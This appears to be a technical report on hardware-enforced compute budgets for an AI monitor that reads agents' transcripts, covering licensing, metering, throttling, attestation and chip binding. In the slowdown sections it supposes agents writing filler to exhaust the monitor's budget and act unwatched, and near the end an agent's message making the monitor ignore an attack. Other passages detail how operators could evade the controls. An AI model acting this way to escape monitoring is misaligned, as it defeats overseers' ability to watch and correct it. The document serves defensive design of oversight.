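The owner could also save licenses for later. The license in Petrie's example has no expiry date, so an owner could collect licenses for months and keep its chips running after the issuer refused to send more. Petrie suggests that the issuer demand attested proof that the chip has used its old licenses before sending new ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest giving each chip a real-time clock, which keeps the date even when the power is off, so that licenses can expire. An attacker might slow such a clock by changing its temperature or power supply. Expiry still seems the better choice for a monitor, because requiring the owner to use up old licenses would give it a reason to find extra work for the chips.

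None of these defenses helps if someone steals the issuer's signing key, because the chip would accept the thief's licenses as genuine.

### What a cycle meter means for an idle monitor

Petrie chose clock cycles because all AI chips can count them and because the design only had to turn chips on or off. O'Gara and colleagues cite the choice with approval and call cycles an effective proxy for the number of operations used in training. That is fair for training, since developers try to keep their chips busy until the run ends. But the clock also runs while a chip is idle, so a cycle meter limits how long the chip is on, and a monitor may spend most of its time waiting for agents to write something.

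In the example, one day's transcripts keep a single accelerator busy for 40,000 seconds. Eight accelerators running all day provide 691,200 accelerator-seconds, so the monitor uses about 6% of them. Many chips slow their clocks when idle, which would make the licenses last somewhat longer, but the issuer would still have to allow enough cycles for all eight to run through the day. At their sustained speed, the chips could use those cycles to perform almost nine times the budgeted 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the operator could use any compute the monitor didn't.

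A smaller allowance would force the chips off for part of the day. All eight together could read the day's transcripts in 83 minutes and then shut down, but if an agent misbehaved just afterwards, the monitor would not read about it for more than 22 hours. Each shutdown would also waste any allowance left on the meters.

The company could instead license only one accelerator for continuous use. That accelerator could do about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, which is close to the intended budget. The issuer could keep licenses for the other seven in reserve for an incident. This solution is crude and leaves no spare chip if the one accelerator fails, but it would work with the simplest kind of meter.

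A meter that counts arithmetic operations would suit a monitor much better, because idle time wouldn't use up the quota. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes offline licenses with quotas in FLOP. The security circuits in the 2025 design also count operations. Petrie would spread thousands of them across a chip, each with its own allowance. The allowance starts at zero at power-on, rises when the circuit receives a valid license, and falls by one with each operation the circuit permits. When it reaches zero, the circuit stops doing a small job the rest of the chip depends on, such as routing data. Each circuit takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would add about 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator.

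A license for a set number of clock cycles limits the rate of use as well as the total, because a chip can't get through a day's cycles in much less than a day. A license in FLOP limits only the total, so a monitor with a weekly license could use it all on Monday. Enforcing a daily budget in FLOP therefore takes either daily licenses or a trusted clock.

The other problem is that a low reading from an operation counter may not look suspicious on a monitor. If a chip in a training cluster ran all week and reported hardly any operations, that would be suspicious, but on a monitor it could just mean that the agents weren't doing much. Running time wouldn't show whether the count was accurate, but power use might, because a busy accelerator draws far more power than an idle one.

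### What companies and researchers have built

Intel already sells Xeon server processors with certain functions that customers must buy licenses to unlock, under the name Intel On Demand. This is good evidence that a large chipmaker can sell hardware with locked functions, activate them later, and make a business of it.

Licensing extra functions on Xeons is much weaker evidence for a compute limit on a monitor. Xeons are general-purpose processors rather than AI accelerators, and a customer who doesn't buy the extra functions still has a working processor. A monitor's chip would have to stop altogether, even if someone was trying to exceed its budget. CNAS similarly notes that companies don't usually design the security features in commercial chips to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the hardware.

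In 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept in firmware would take about three months to develop and a more robust version about six. Chips might receive it within a year. Petrie based the estimate partly on Nvidia's product documentation for a version of the H100, which lists secure boot and rollback protection. Rollback protection implies that the chip has some secure permanent memory, but the documentation doesn't state how much of it is free. Petrie called the estimate rough because details of the chips' design are not public. CNAS expected early firmware versions to be possible in the short term, and estimated that adequate hardware security would take leading chip companies 18 months to 4 years.

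More than two years later, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated offline licensing on a data-center accelerator. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and rated on-chip metering "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari took the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, and worked from published literature, so the review could have missed private work at a chipmaker.

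Secure boot keeps outside researchers from installing a licensing system on an existing accelerator, however simple it is to write, so a prototype would require Nvidia or another chipmaker to be willing to install it. The lack of a prototype therefore doesn't show that Petrie was wrong about the amount of work.

Ansari considers the counters already in the H100 the cheapest starting point. They record operations, memory accesses and power use, among other things, and a chipmaker could add logic that stops the chip at a licensed maximum. They are the weakest option against an attacker, because firmware can access them and Nvidia built them for debugging. Ansari would use them where the operator cooperates and reserve designs with a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure for cases that need more assurance. A company that has agreed to an audit of its monitor is probably cooperative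 enough for the counters to be useful, provided the auditor doesn't treat their readings as proof.

The nearest thing to a working prototype runs on a much smaller device, a development board with an FPGA, which is a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate that releases work to an accelerator only after a separate authority has approved it. Each job is one matrix multiplication, and its instructions specify where to find the data, where to put the result and how large the matrices are. The authority encrypts these instructions with a sequence number and adds a code that reveals any change. The gate holds back the whole job until it has checked the code and confirmed that the sequence number is higher than the last one. It marks the approval as used before passing on any instruction, so a job that fails partway can't run again.

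El-Hadedy tested the gate with a small language model that needs 210 jobs each time it runs. The gate released all 21,000 approved jobs. It released none of the 12,600 jobs that El-Hadedy had altered and none of the 2,100 that had already run. The gate added about 10 microseconds to the start of each job, which typically took 0.7 to 2.1 milliseconds to run. El-Hadedy also proved mathematically that the gate's control logic never releases a job that hasn't passed both checks, whatever inputs the logic receives.

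This is strong evidence that a simple circuit can check approvals and reject repeats without slowing an accelerator much. The gate also avoids the shortage of permanent memory, because trusted software loads a new key at every restart and approvals made under the old key stop working. But El-Hadedy assumes that attackers can't reset the gate, load their own key or reconfigure the chip, which is a lot to assume if the operator controls the machine.

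The gate has no built-in compute allowance, but an issuer could use it to enforce one. Multiplying two matrices takes about 2 × *M* × *N* × *K* operations, where *M*, *N* and *K* are their dimensions, and every job includes all three. The issuer could add up the operations it approves and stop approving jobs when the total reaches the budget, without trusting a meter on the chip.

If the example monitor has 32 layers with seven multiplications in each, and reads 8,000 tokens at a time, the authority would have to approve about 28 million jobs for every billion tokens. At a billion tokens a day, that is about 320 approvals a second. El-Hadedy didn't measure how long the authority takes to prepare and deliver them. The monitor would also stop reading as soon as it lost contact with the authority, whereas a chip with a week's license could keep running for days.

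## Slowing or stopping the chip at the limit

Suppose the example company's agents write 4 billion tokens in a day instead of the usual 1 billion, perhaps because one of them is producing filler. The monitor's daily budget of 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP covers about 2 billion tokens, so at a steady rate it runs out in 12 hours. An emergency reserve would only delay this. The limit's designer has to choose between stopping the monitor while the agents continue, stopping both, and slowing the monitor so that unread transcripts queue up.

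If only the monitor stops, the company loses nothing at the time. The people the agents might harm bear the risk, and they may be outside the company, as Hugging Face was in July 2026. An agent that used up the monitor's budget with filler could then act unwatched for the rest of the day.

Stopping the agents when the monitor stops protects outsiders, but the company loses half a day's work, and an agent that stops partway through changing a database could leave it broken. Any agent could also shut down all the others by writing enough filler to push the monitor to its limit. A limit on the monitor's chips can't stop the agents by itself, because they run on other machines. The company would need a separate gate that passes on the agents' actions only while the monitor keeps sending signed messages to show that it is running.

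If the agents wait for a slowed monitor, the company's work slows down too. If they don't wait, outsiders bear the risk again, because the monitor may not read about an attack until it is over. The backlog can also last beyond the busy day. At 5,000 tokens a second, the monitor would fall about 1.8 billion tokens behind in those 12 hours. Even if traffic returned to normal the next morning, it would need almost two more daily budgets to catch up.

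The best compromise is probably to slow the monitor, let the agents continue with low-risk actions such as reading files, and hold riskier actions until the monitor has read what led up to them.

### Throttling a language model

Ma and Forzani object to shutting down a whole chip because it also stops any harmless work and creates a single point of failure. With two colleagues at Princeton University, they looked for ways to slow AI work by degrees. They simulated an Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU from 2020, running the matrix multiplications and attention calculations that take up most of a language model's running time. They based the sizes of these calculations on DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. They cut the capacity, bandwidth or clock speed of various parts of the chip's memory system to as little as an eighth, or made delays up to eight times longer, and measured how much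 the work slowed.

The results depend heavily on whether the model is reading its prompt, a stage called prefill, or writing its response. During prefill, the chip keeps the data it reuses in the L2 cache, a fast memory that all its cores share. If the cache shrinks, the chip has to fetch that data repeatedly from its slower main memory. A delay in any single fetch hardly matters, because the cores have plenty of other arithmetic to do while they wait.

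In decode, when the model generates its answer, the chip does little arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches, so the cores soon run out of other work and any delay in fetching data slows them down. A smaller cache makes almost no difference because the chip seldom reuses cached data.

Ma and Forzani settled on four controls. The table shows how much performance the simulated chip lost when they cut each resource to an eighth or, for the delay, made it eight times longer:

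| Control | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Cycles to settle in prefill | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | About 80,000 | 5,120 |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% | Not reported | 10,680 |
| Fewer L2 responses | 66% | 19% | 5,000 to 7,000 | 10,400 |
| Fewer shared-memory ports | 63% | 17% | About 5,000 | 0 |

Two of the four controls slightly exceed the paper's rough ceiling of 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), but all four are tiny compared with the rest of the chip, and their designs are simple. The cache control stops the chip from putting new data in part of the cache. It takes longest to settle because old data stay there until something replaces them. The delay control holds each request in a buffer, and the response control lets the cache respond only once every few cycles. The port control reduces how many sections of shared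 memory, a smaller store inside each core, can respond at once.

At the A100's clock speed of 1.41 billion cycles a second, 5,000 cycles take about 4 microseconds and 80,000 take about 57. Either would be quick enough for a monitor. The paper gives the longer time as about 50 milliseconds, which appears to be a mistake.

A monitor that reads a lot and writes little does most of its work in prefill. The smaller cache would slow it the most, but limiting the shared-memory ports looks like the better choice. The port limit settles fastest and most steadily, and the chip could apply it to some cores while the others run at full speed. The longer delay would hardly affect reading but would slow writing by 80%, so it could still be useful to an auditor who wanted the monitor to keep reading everything but worried about how much it reasoned.

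The operator may also be able to get around the throttle by exploiting the difference between prefill and decode. The monitor could read in batches of 128 tokens instead of thousands. Ma and Forzani found that the prefill controls become less effective as the chip processes fewer tokens at once, and the 3% loss from a smaller cache is for a batch of 128. On the example accelerator, the memory can deliver the model's parameters about 190 times a second, which would allow up to 24,000 tokens a second at that batch size. The real figure would be lower, but probably well above the 5,000 that an 80% cut would leave.

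Ma and Forzani argue that rewriting the software would gain little, because the programs they tested already adapt to the resources available. Their argument doesn't rule out changing the batch size. Lengthening the delay while shrinking the cache would probably close the gap, and they suggest combining controls for mixed workloads.

### Why a slower chip can still exceed its budget

A throttled chip can keep computing after its budget runs out, but more slowly. Each of the company's eight accelerators has a daily allowance of 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which it can use up in 10,000 seconds at its sustained speed. If it then runs at a fifth of that speed for the rest of the day, it does another 6.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that rate, the eight together would do about 2.5 times their combined daily budget.

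The company could instead switch off seven accelerators and throttle the eighth. The overrun would then be at most 6.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 19% of the budget, and the issuer could lower the ordinary allowance to make room for it. The remaining accelerator would process 5,000 tokens a second, a little under half of normal traffic, so the company would need a good way to choose which transcripts to process first.

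Ma and Forzani also tested six GPU programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics programs. Their controls slowed these much less, except for one that relied on shared memory. They consider the smaller slowdown an advantage because a throttled chip stays useful for other work. For a compute budget it is a drawback, because the operator could keep running that work at close to full speed.

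Lowering the chip's clock speeds would probably suit a budget better because it slows all kinds of work, though Ma and Forzani set this option aside for the same reason. When they cut the clock speed of the interconnect, which carries data around the chip, to an eighth, the chip lost 87% of its performance in prefill and 59% in decode. GPUs already have circuits for changing their clock speeds.

All of these results come from simulation, and nobody has put the controls in a real chip. Ma and Forzani expect the same pattern on newer GPUs, which have similar memory systems, but they say the ranking of the controls could change. They also assume that nobody can alter the chip, and they leave open how to detect misbehavior that calls for throttling. A compute budget avoids the detection problem because the meter can trigger the throttle when the budget reaches zero, as long as nobody can interfere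 with the connection between the meter and the throttle.

### Switching the chip off

The off-switch that Petrie designed in 2025 would use thousands of security circuits, or blocks, to stop the chip completely. Petrie describes each block as a deadman's switch, which cuts off the chip unless permission keeps arriving. An ordinary "off" message, by contrast, might never reach a chip that someone had shielded and disconnected from the internet. For a monitor, an expired license would therefore have the same effect as an exhausted budget.

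To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. One common attack briefly disturbs a chip's power supply to make the chip skip a security check. Here, that attack would have to work on thousands of separate circuits, which could run their checks at random times. Petrie's main aim is to stop someone from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. An attacker with only eight chips might put more effort into each one, although buying another accelerator would be far cheaper.

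Petrie would also mix several kinds of block in one chip, in case one had a flaw. One kind uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits that the issuer also knows, and for each license it requests the values of 50 of them from the issuer. If the chip needs about 100 licenses over five years, an eavesdropper would learn at most half of the bits and would then have to guess about 25 of the 50 in a new request, which would take about a year at one guess a second. This works for monthly licenses but not for a daily budget, because daily requests could reveal most of the bits within a year.

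When its allowance runs out, a chip might produce faulty results before it stops completely. Each block counts only the operations it permits, so the blocks might not all reach zero together, and Petrie notes that a fault in any part of a chip would make its overall computation faulty. That is fine if the aim is to make a stolen chip useless, but a monitor running on the chip could briefly raise false alarms or clear a dangerous transcript. The monitor's software should therefore warn the operator and shut down before the allowance reaches zero.

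Petrie's paper describes a design and reports no working chip. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate use and that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture. Ansari calls Petrie's design the most detailed one for a hardware off-switch but describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical.

### A processor that approves the work

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would add a second processor that checks work against a set of rules before the accelerator does it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which this processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world, with both inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Data and instructions pass through an interlock, and the accelerator carries out only instructions the processor has marked as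 permitted. If the work breaks a rule, the processor can block the accelerator's communications or reduce its power.

This processor could carry out the whole plan for when the compute budget runs out, unlike an off-switch with a fixed function. It could slow the monitor at one limit, stop it at another, and give the operator a signed record of when each happened. Authorized parties could change the rules later through a firmware update.

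It could also let several accelerators share a budget, which Petrie's licenses for individual chips don't allow. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out how to count FLOP across a group:

1. Each accelerator's processor starts a count of the FLOP that accelerator performs.
2. When the accelerator sends data to another, its processor attaches a list of every accelerator that contributed to the data, with the count for each.
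3. The receiving processor adds any new accelerators to its own list. Where both lists include the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count.
4. The total is the sum of the counts on the list, and the processor can halt the work when the total reaches a limit.

Keeping a separate count for each accelerator prevents the system from counting the same work twice. Suppose one accelerator does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each kept only a running total, the first would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and report 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a list of counts for a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small enough to be practical.

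The method is designed for training, where all the accelerators contribute to one model, so it would need changes to work on a monitor. The company's eight accelerators might read separate transcripts and never exchange data, so their processors would have to exchange counts on a schedule. The counts also reset to zero after a restart. To keep developers from using restarts to split up a large training run, Petrie and Aarne would have someone audit any outside data or delay it, possibly for months. A monitor has to read new transcripts right away, so its processors would have to keep their counts through a restart.

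Prototypes have covered only part of this design. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that a proof of concept was under way, using off-the-shelf parts that cost less than $5,000 per unit. They didn't intend it to meet all their security requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described an existing prototype that takes detailed measurements of an accelerator's power use. Those measurements are useful for checking a meter, but taking them is much easier than approving every instruction before it runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expresses confidence that some version is feasible, but warns that early versions may be less secure and support only simpler rules.

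### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already sold a chip that slowed down for one kind of work. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to get them. That February, Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that halved the card's speed at mining Ethereum. According to TechPowerUp, the limiter reportedly detected the calculations typical of mining and lowered the chip's clock speed.

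Nvidia told reporters that this was "not just a driver thing" (a driver is the software an operating system uses to control a device). Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* explains that the driver, the chip and the card's startup firmware had to complete a secure handshake.

The limiter failed within weeks without anyone attacking it. In March, Nvidia released a test driver, version 470.05, to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing program. The driver accidentally included internal development code that removed the limit in some configurations. Notebookcheck reports that it raised the card's mining speed from 25 million to between 45 and 50 million hashes a second. A hash is one of the calculations that miners repeat to earn coins.

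The card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but it had no expiry date and people could keep sharing copies (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. Some of the limiter's other checks also kept working, including one on the card's connection to the computer.

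This is strong evidence that a signature check doesn't protect a limit from the manufacturer's own mistakes. Rollback protection might not have helped, because a miner could have refused to install the update that blocked the faulty driver. The flexHEG proposals go further and would block any chip that goes too long without an update, for example three months. That would eventually have forced miners to replace the driver. If the chip runs a monitor, the same rule would leave the agents unwatched when the operator misses an update, so the chip should give plenty of warning.

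The limiter also had to recognize mining before it could slow it. Some earlier reports that miners had broken it were wrong. *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* (Tyson, 2021) explains that those miners were collecting a different currency, Ravencoin, so they didn't need to break a limiter aimed at Ethereum.

A budget that counts every operation doesn't have this weakness, because changing the kind of work doesn't change the count. The weakness would return if the chip also had to make sure the budget was used only for monitoring. Petrie and Aarne consider having the guarantee processor identify work from patterns in power, memory use and communication. They warn that it would sometimes block permitted work and sometimes miss forbidden work. Someone who didn't mind being caught could keep changing a forbidden program until it passed. A false alarm on a graphics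 card slows down a game, but one on a monitoring system's chip could stop the monitoring.

A stricter method is to have the operator declare the exact computation in advance and let the processor check that the accelerator performs it. This suits monitors fairly well because they run the same model all day. Petrie and Aarne say that advance declarations work for a fixed number of steps with a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. They don't work for models that choose which parameters to use as they go, so the processor would have to log those models' operations as they happened. The processor could check the accelerator's work by repeating a random sample of its calculations. Keeping up with one of the 192 cores in an Nvidia Blackwell chip would take roughly 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

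Even an exact match wouldn't show what the monitor was reading, because the arithmetic is the same for an agent's transcript and an employee's email. The processor would also have to check the source of the text, for instance by accepting only transcripts signed by the machines that run the agents.

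## Binding the monitor to particular chips

A meter or throttle limits only the chip that contains it, so a budget is useless if the company can move its monitor to a cluster without meters. The auditor therefore needs the monitor to stop working, or at least to lose its official standing, on any other machine.

Three things could move:

- The model weights are the monitor's parameters. A machine that has them can do the monitor's work.
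- The verdict key is the secret key that signs the monitor's reports. Whoever holds it can send alerts and all-clears that the company's other systems accept as genuine.
- Data access is the monitor's permission to fetch transcripts. A machine with that permission can read everything the monitor can.

The monitor's authority consists of its verdict key and data access. A copy of the weights without these is an ordinary language model, and a different model that had both could take over the monitor's job.

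Authority is usually tied to a particular chip with a non-transferable key, which the chip creates or stores so that the key never has to leave it. Other systems then deal only with machines that can prove they hold an approved key and run approved software. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a manufacturer that checks a customer's device this way before releasing an AI model to it, or the key to an encrypted model already on the device. The example concerns protecting the manufacturer's intellectual property, but the same steps would work for a monitor.

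### From a secret in the chip to a running monitor

Binding a monitor to a chip starts with a secret number, different in every chip, that chipmakers usually store in fuses. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open design for a root of trust inside data-center chips, keeps the secret encrypted in the fuses. When the chip powers on, dedicated circuits decrypt the secret, derive other keys from it, and erase the decrypted copy, so software can never read it.

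A chip can instead derive its secret key from small random manufacturing differences. Engineers call this a physical unclonable function. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version that uses variations in the enclosure around the chip, so cutting the enclosure open destroys the key. A version that uses variations in the chip's memory doesn't protect the rest of the chip in this way. Ansari notes that the security and feasibility of using these functions to identify chips need more research.

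The source of the secret also matters, because if factory equipment generates it and copies it into the chip, another copy may survive outside. O'Gara and colleagues recommend generating keys on the chip for this reason. With Caliptra, the manufacturer can do either, or combine a number from the chip with one from outside, so an auditor would have to ask which method the manufacturer used.

Next, the chip derives a key pair from its secret and sends the public key to the manufacturer, which vouches for the chip by signing a certificate for that key. The public key doesn't need to be secret, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who could replace it in transit might get the manufacturer to certify the attacker's own key.

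A certificate shows that a chip is genuine, but not that it is one of the eight. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to a company that wants to let only its own laptops onto its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The auditor can solve this with an allowlist of the eight chips' public keys. Anyone who can edit the list can move the monitor to other chips, so the operator must not control the list.

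The machine then records what software it starts, a process called measured boot. Before each layer of software starts the next, it computes a hash of the next layer, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes. The record shows exactly which version ran, even if it was an old signed version with flaws that secure boot may accept.

Many servers keep these hashes in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component with registers that software can add to but not overwrite. Each new measurement changes a register as follows:

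new value = hash(old value, hash of the next layer)

A program that starts late can't erase a TPM's record of what started before it. But a TPM doesn't take measurements, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, so it depends on other components for accurate ones. If the TPM is a separate chip on the circuit board, an attacker with reasonable skill and physical access can also tamper with the wires that connect it. CHIPS Alliance gives this as a reason to put the root of trust inside the main chip.

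The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a specification that Caliptra follows, builds the measurements into the keys themselves:

secret 1 = F(device secret, hash of layer 1)

secret 2 = F(secret 1, hash of layer 2)

*F* is a one-way function, so nobody can work backward from its result to the secret that went in. Each layer receives its own secret but not the one before it. If someone alters layer 1, both secrets change, and so do the signing keys the chip derives from them. The altered software therefore can't sign as the approved version. Caliptra also includes the chip's debug settings in the calculation, because some of them would let an operator read private data.

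The auditor's server can now send the machine a fresh random number, which the machine signs together with its measurements and returns with its certificates. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) standardizes this exchange. *Caliptra*, an introduction to the Caliptra design by the security company wolfSSL, describes SPDM as the protocol used when a third party needs a machine to identify itself. Caliptra can sign the machine's replies.

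If the signatures are valid, the key is on the allowlist, and the measurements match an approved version, the server releases the decryption key for the weights. Gloria Z stresses that neither weights nor user data should enter the machine before this check succeeds. The monitor creates its verdict key in protected memory and includes the public half in its attestation so that other systems can verify its verdicts.

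The server has to encrypt what it sends so that only the attested machine can read it. Otherwise, an unapproved machine could forward the challenge to one of the eight accelerators, pass back the genuine reply and collect the weights itself.

The monitor can save the weight key for its next restart by sealing it, which means encrypting it with a key that only the same chip can derive. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* specifies separate secrets for attestation and sealing. This is useful because a firmware update should change what the chip attests but doesn't have to make all its stored data unreadable.

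Sealing lets the monitor restart during an attack even if the key server is down, but it also means the server can't stop the monitor by withholding the weights at restart. A company that already depends on daily compute licenses can probably accept this drawback, because the chip will stop within a day if the issuer withholds the next license.

### What accelerators can attest today

Nvidia's H100 can already do much of this. According to Ansari's summary of a RAND report, the chip combines fused keys and secure boot with attestation reports that a TEE on the server's main processor can check.

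A monitor on an H100 would need two attestations. The H100 attests its identity and firmware, and the main processor attests the monitor's software, which runs in a confidential virtual machine (a TEE large enough to hold a whole operating system). Gloria Z explains that a startup program can collect the H100's report and attach it to the processor's. The two chips can also encrypt the data they exchange.

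Neither report automatically covers the weights, so the monitor's software has to hash them as it loads them. Gloria Z warns that a careless method could give two very different models the same hash. This could happen if the software hashed the weights too early in the loading process, or if the method didn't fix their order.

It is less clear how far anyone can rely on the accelerator's report. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open question whether accelerator TEEs can robustly attest the identity of a specific chip or the data it is processing, and notes a lack of independent testing. This uncertainty is a serious weakness for a scheme that depends on recognizing eight particular chips.

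Reuel and colleagues found that most implementations couldn't protect a job that ran across several accelerators. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would, so newer chips may be able to. The example monitor doesn't need this feature because its 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes, which easily fits on one accelerator. Each of the eight accelerators can therefore attest separately and process its own transcripts.

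### Copying the monitor to a larger cluster

Suppose the operator rents 64 accelerators without meters and copies the monitor's entire disk to them. The disk contains the monitor's program and settings, the encrypted weights, and the sealed key to those weights. The operator then tries to run the monitor:

| What the operator tries | Result on the new cluster |
|---|---|
| Start the monitor's program | Works, unless the program is also encrypted |
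| Decrypt the weights | Fails, because only the original chip can unseal the key |
| Request the weight key again | Fails, because the cluster isn't on the allowlist |
| Sign verdicts | Fails, because the verdict key was never on the disk |
| Fetch transcripts as the monitor | Fails, because the transcript server requires an approved attestation |
| Use the old compute licenses | Fails, but the new chips don't need licenses |
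| Run a different model in the same program | Works |
| Collect transcripts directly from the agents' machines | Works, because the operator controls those machines |

An operator that fails to move the official monitor can still build an unofficial one of any size, for example by downloading an open-weight model and giving it the agents' transcripts. Other systems would not accept the unofficial monitor's verdicts, which matters if the company uses verdicts to decide whether agents may take risky actions. It matters much less if the operator wants to read staff email, since that doesn't require a signed verdict.

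The result for the weights also holds only if nobody has ever had an unencrypted copy. The developer's training cluster almost certainly held one, and an old backup or a machine that an engineer used for debugging might also contain one. The weights are a file, and at 10 gigabits a second, a common speed for data-center networks, the example monitor's 16 gigabytes would take about 13 seconds to copy.

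If the operator has such a copy, it can run the model on any suitable hardware. The calculations use only the weights, so they give the same results whether or not the chip has an approved key. Encrypting the weights later, removing a chip from the allowlist or destroying the original machines would not prevent this. The company could switch to a new model that has only ever existed inside attested machines, but the operator could still run the old one.

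The verdict key is easier to protect because the monitor creates it inside protected memory, and no earlier copy exists. Stealing it would require attacking the hardware or software. If that happened, the auditor could remove the key from the list of approved signers, making the stolen copy useless for new verdicts.

Restricting data access gives only partial control, because the transcript server can refuse an unapproved machine but can't take back transcripts it has already sent to an approved one. The approved software must therefore not save transcripts unencrypted or send them elsewhere.

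### Replacing a failed chip

When an accelerator breaks, its non-transferable key is lost with it. The replacement has to create its own key, which the auditor adds to the allowlist. A dishonest operator could therefore report that a working accelerator had failed, get a ninth approved, and keep using both.

The auditor should therefore remove the old key before approving the new one, and the issuer should stop sending licenses for the old chip. With daily licenses, an operator who made a false report would gain at most one extra allowance of 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, an eighth of the monitor's daily budget. With 30-day licenses, the operator could gain nearly four days of the monitor's full budget.

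The old chip may also still hold the weight key in sealed form. A chip that has really failed can't confirm that it has erased anything, so the auditor would have to watch someone destroy it or take it away. Sending it back to the manufacturer for repair is also risky. CHIPS Alliance warns that Caliptra's protections may not hold if an attacker can read the fuses of a chip that has re-entered the supply chain.

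It would be simpler for the auditor to approve a ninth accelerator in advance and keep it in a sealed box without a license. The monitor would get a replacement quickly, and the auditor could still see whether anyone had opened the box, but the company would have to pay for an accelerator that is idle most of the time.

Stronger physical protection makes repairs harder. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a tamper-proof enclosure may keep the operator from servicing the chips inside. If one enclosure held all eight chips, a single failure could mean replacing everything. The researchers also suggest pairing components so that a chip works only with its paired parts. This would make it harder to move a chip to another machine, but a legitimate repair would need someone with the authority to pair the new part.

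If the only copy of the weights is sealed to one chip, it becomes unreadable when that chip fails. The company therefore needs a master copy as a backup, encrypted with a key that the operator can't use alone. The developer and the auditor could each hold half of the key. Together they could still move the monitor to any chip, but neither could do so without the other knowing.

The verdict key doesn't need a backup, which would only give an attacker another copy to steal. A replacement chip can create a new key, and the old public key will still verify the verdicts that the old chip signed.

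### Updates and revocation

A firmware update changes the measurements, so the auditor has to approve the new version before the operator installs it. Otherwise, the updated accelerators would fail their next attestation and lose access to the transcripts. The operator could update one accelerator at a time while the others kept working. Since a single accelerator can read a normal day's transcripts in about 11 hours, the monitor wouldn't fall behind.

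Both the manufacturer and the chip's owner must sign Caliptra's firmware, so neither can install an update alone. CHIPS Alliance designed this to give owners control over their own machines. For the monitor, the owner is the company under audit, so it would make more sense for the auditor to hold the owner's signing key or share it with the company.

Gloria Z argues that auditors should treat a deployment as insecure as soon as a newer version fixes a flaw in the version it runs. Applied strictly, that rule would cut off a monitor whenever a fix came out before its operator could install it. A better rule would set a short deadline for installing fixes to ordinary flaws and require immediate cutoffs only for flaws that expose keys or weights. While a monitor was cut off, the company would have to hold back the agents' riskier actions.

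Revoking a chip's certificate is awkward too. Manufacturers issue Caliptra chips certificates that end in the year 9999, so they effectively never expire. CHIPS Alliance recommends that manufacturers run an online service that reports which certificates they have revoked. An auditor with eight chips can delete the relevant key from the allowlist instead of relying on that service. Revoking the manufacturer's own signing certificate would be far more disruptive, because it would affect every chip the manufacturer had certified with it.

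The auditor also has to trust the manufacturer not to certify a fake chip and not to leak the secrets of real ones. Caliptra reduces this dependence with a second identity. After delivery, the owner has the chip permanently store a new random number in one of two spare sets of fuses. The chip combines that number with its original secret to derive new keys. Someone who stole the original secret at the factory could not derive the new keys.

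This protection depends on how the owner registers the new identity. A thief with the original secret could submit a forged identity that looked genuine, so CHIPS Alliance warns that the manufacturer's certificate can't be the only evidence during registration. In Caliptra's threat model, the owner is the party being protected, but a monitor's auditor also has to guard against the owner. The auditor should therefore be in the room when each chip creates its new identity, and connect to the chip directly.

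### What a valid attestation leaves open

Attestation can show that an approved chip answered the challenge and that it started approved software. If the approved software has a flaw or ignores half the transcripts, its attestation will still be valid. Someone has to examine the code separately and test whether the model monitors well.

The measurements may also leave something out. Gloria Z cites the security company Trail of Bits' audit of WhatsApp's private AI system, which identified incomplete measurement as an important source of vulnerabilities. Settings and startup options can change what a program does without changing the program. For example, a monitor might have a setting for how suspicious a transcript must be to trigger an alert. If the measurements didn't cover that setting, the operator could turn off nearly all alerts and still pass every check. Tinfoil, a company that sells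 private AI services, measures its configuration file and has a startup program enforce it.

The fresh random number proves that the chip signed its reply after the auditor sent the challenge, but the measurements in the reply may date from the last restart. If an attacker takes over the monitor's operating system an hour after startup, more frequent challenges might return the same clean measurements. Regular restarts would help unless the attacker had found a way to get back in. Birkholz and colleagues add that a machine's state can change immediately after it replies.

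A monitor's behavior can also change without any change to its software. If an agent's message causes the monitor to ignore an attack, the monitor's weights and code stay the same, and so do their hashes.

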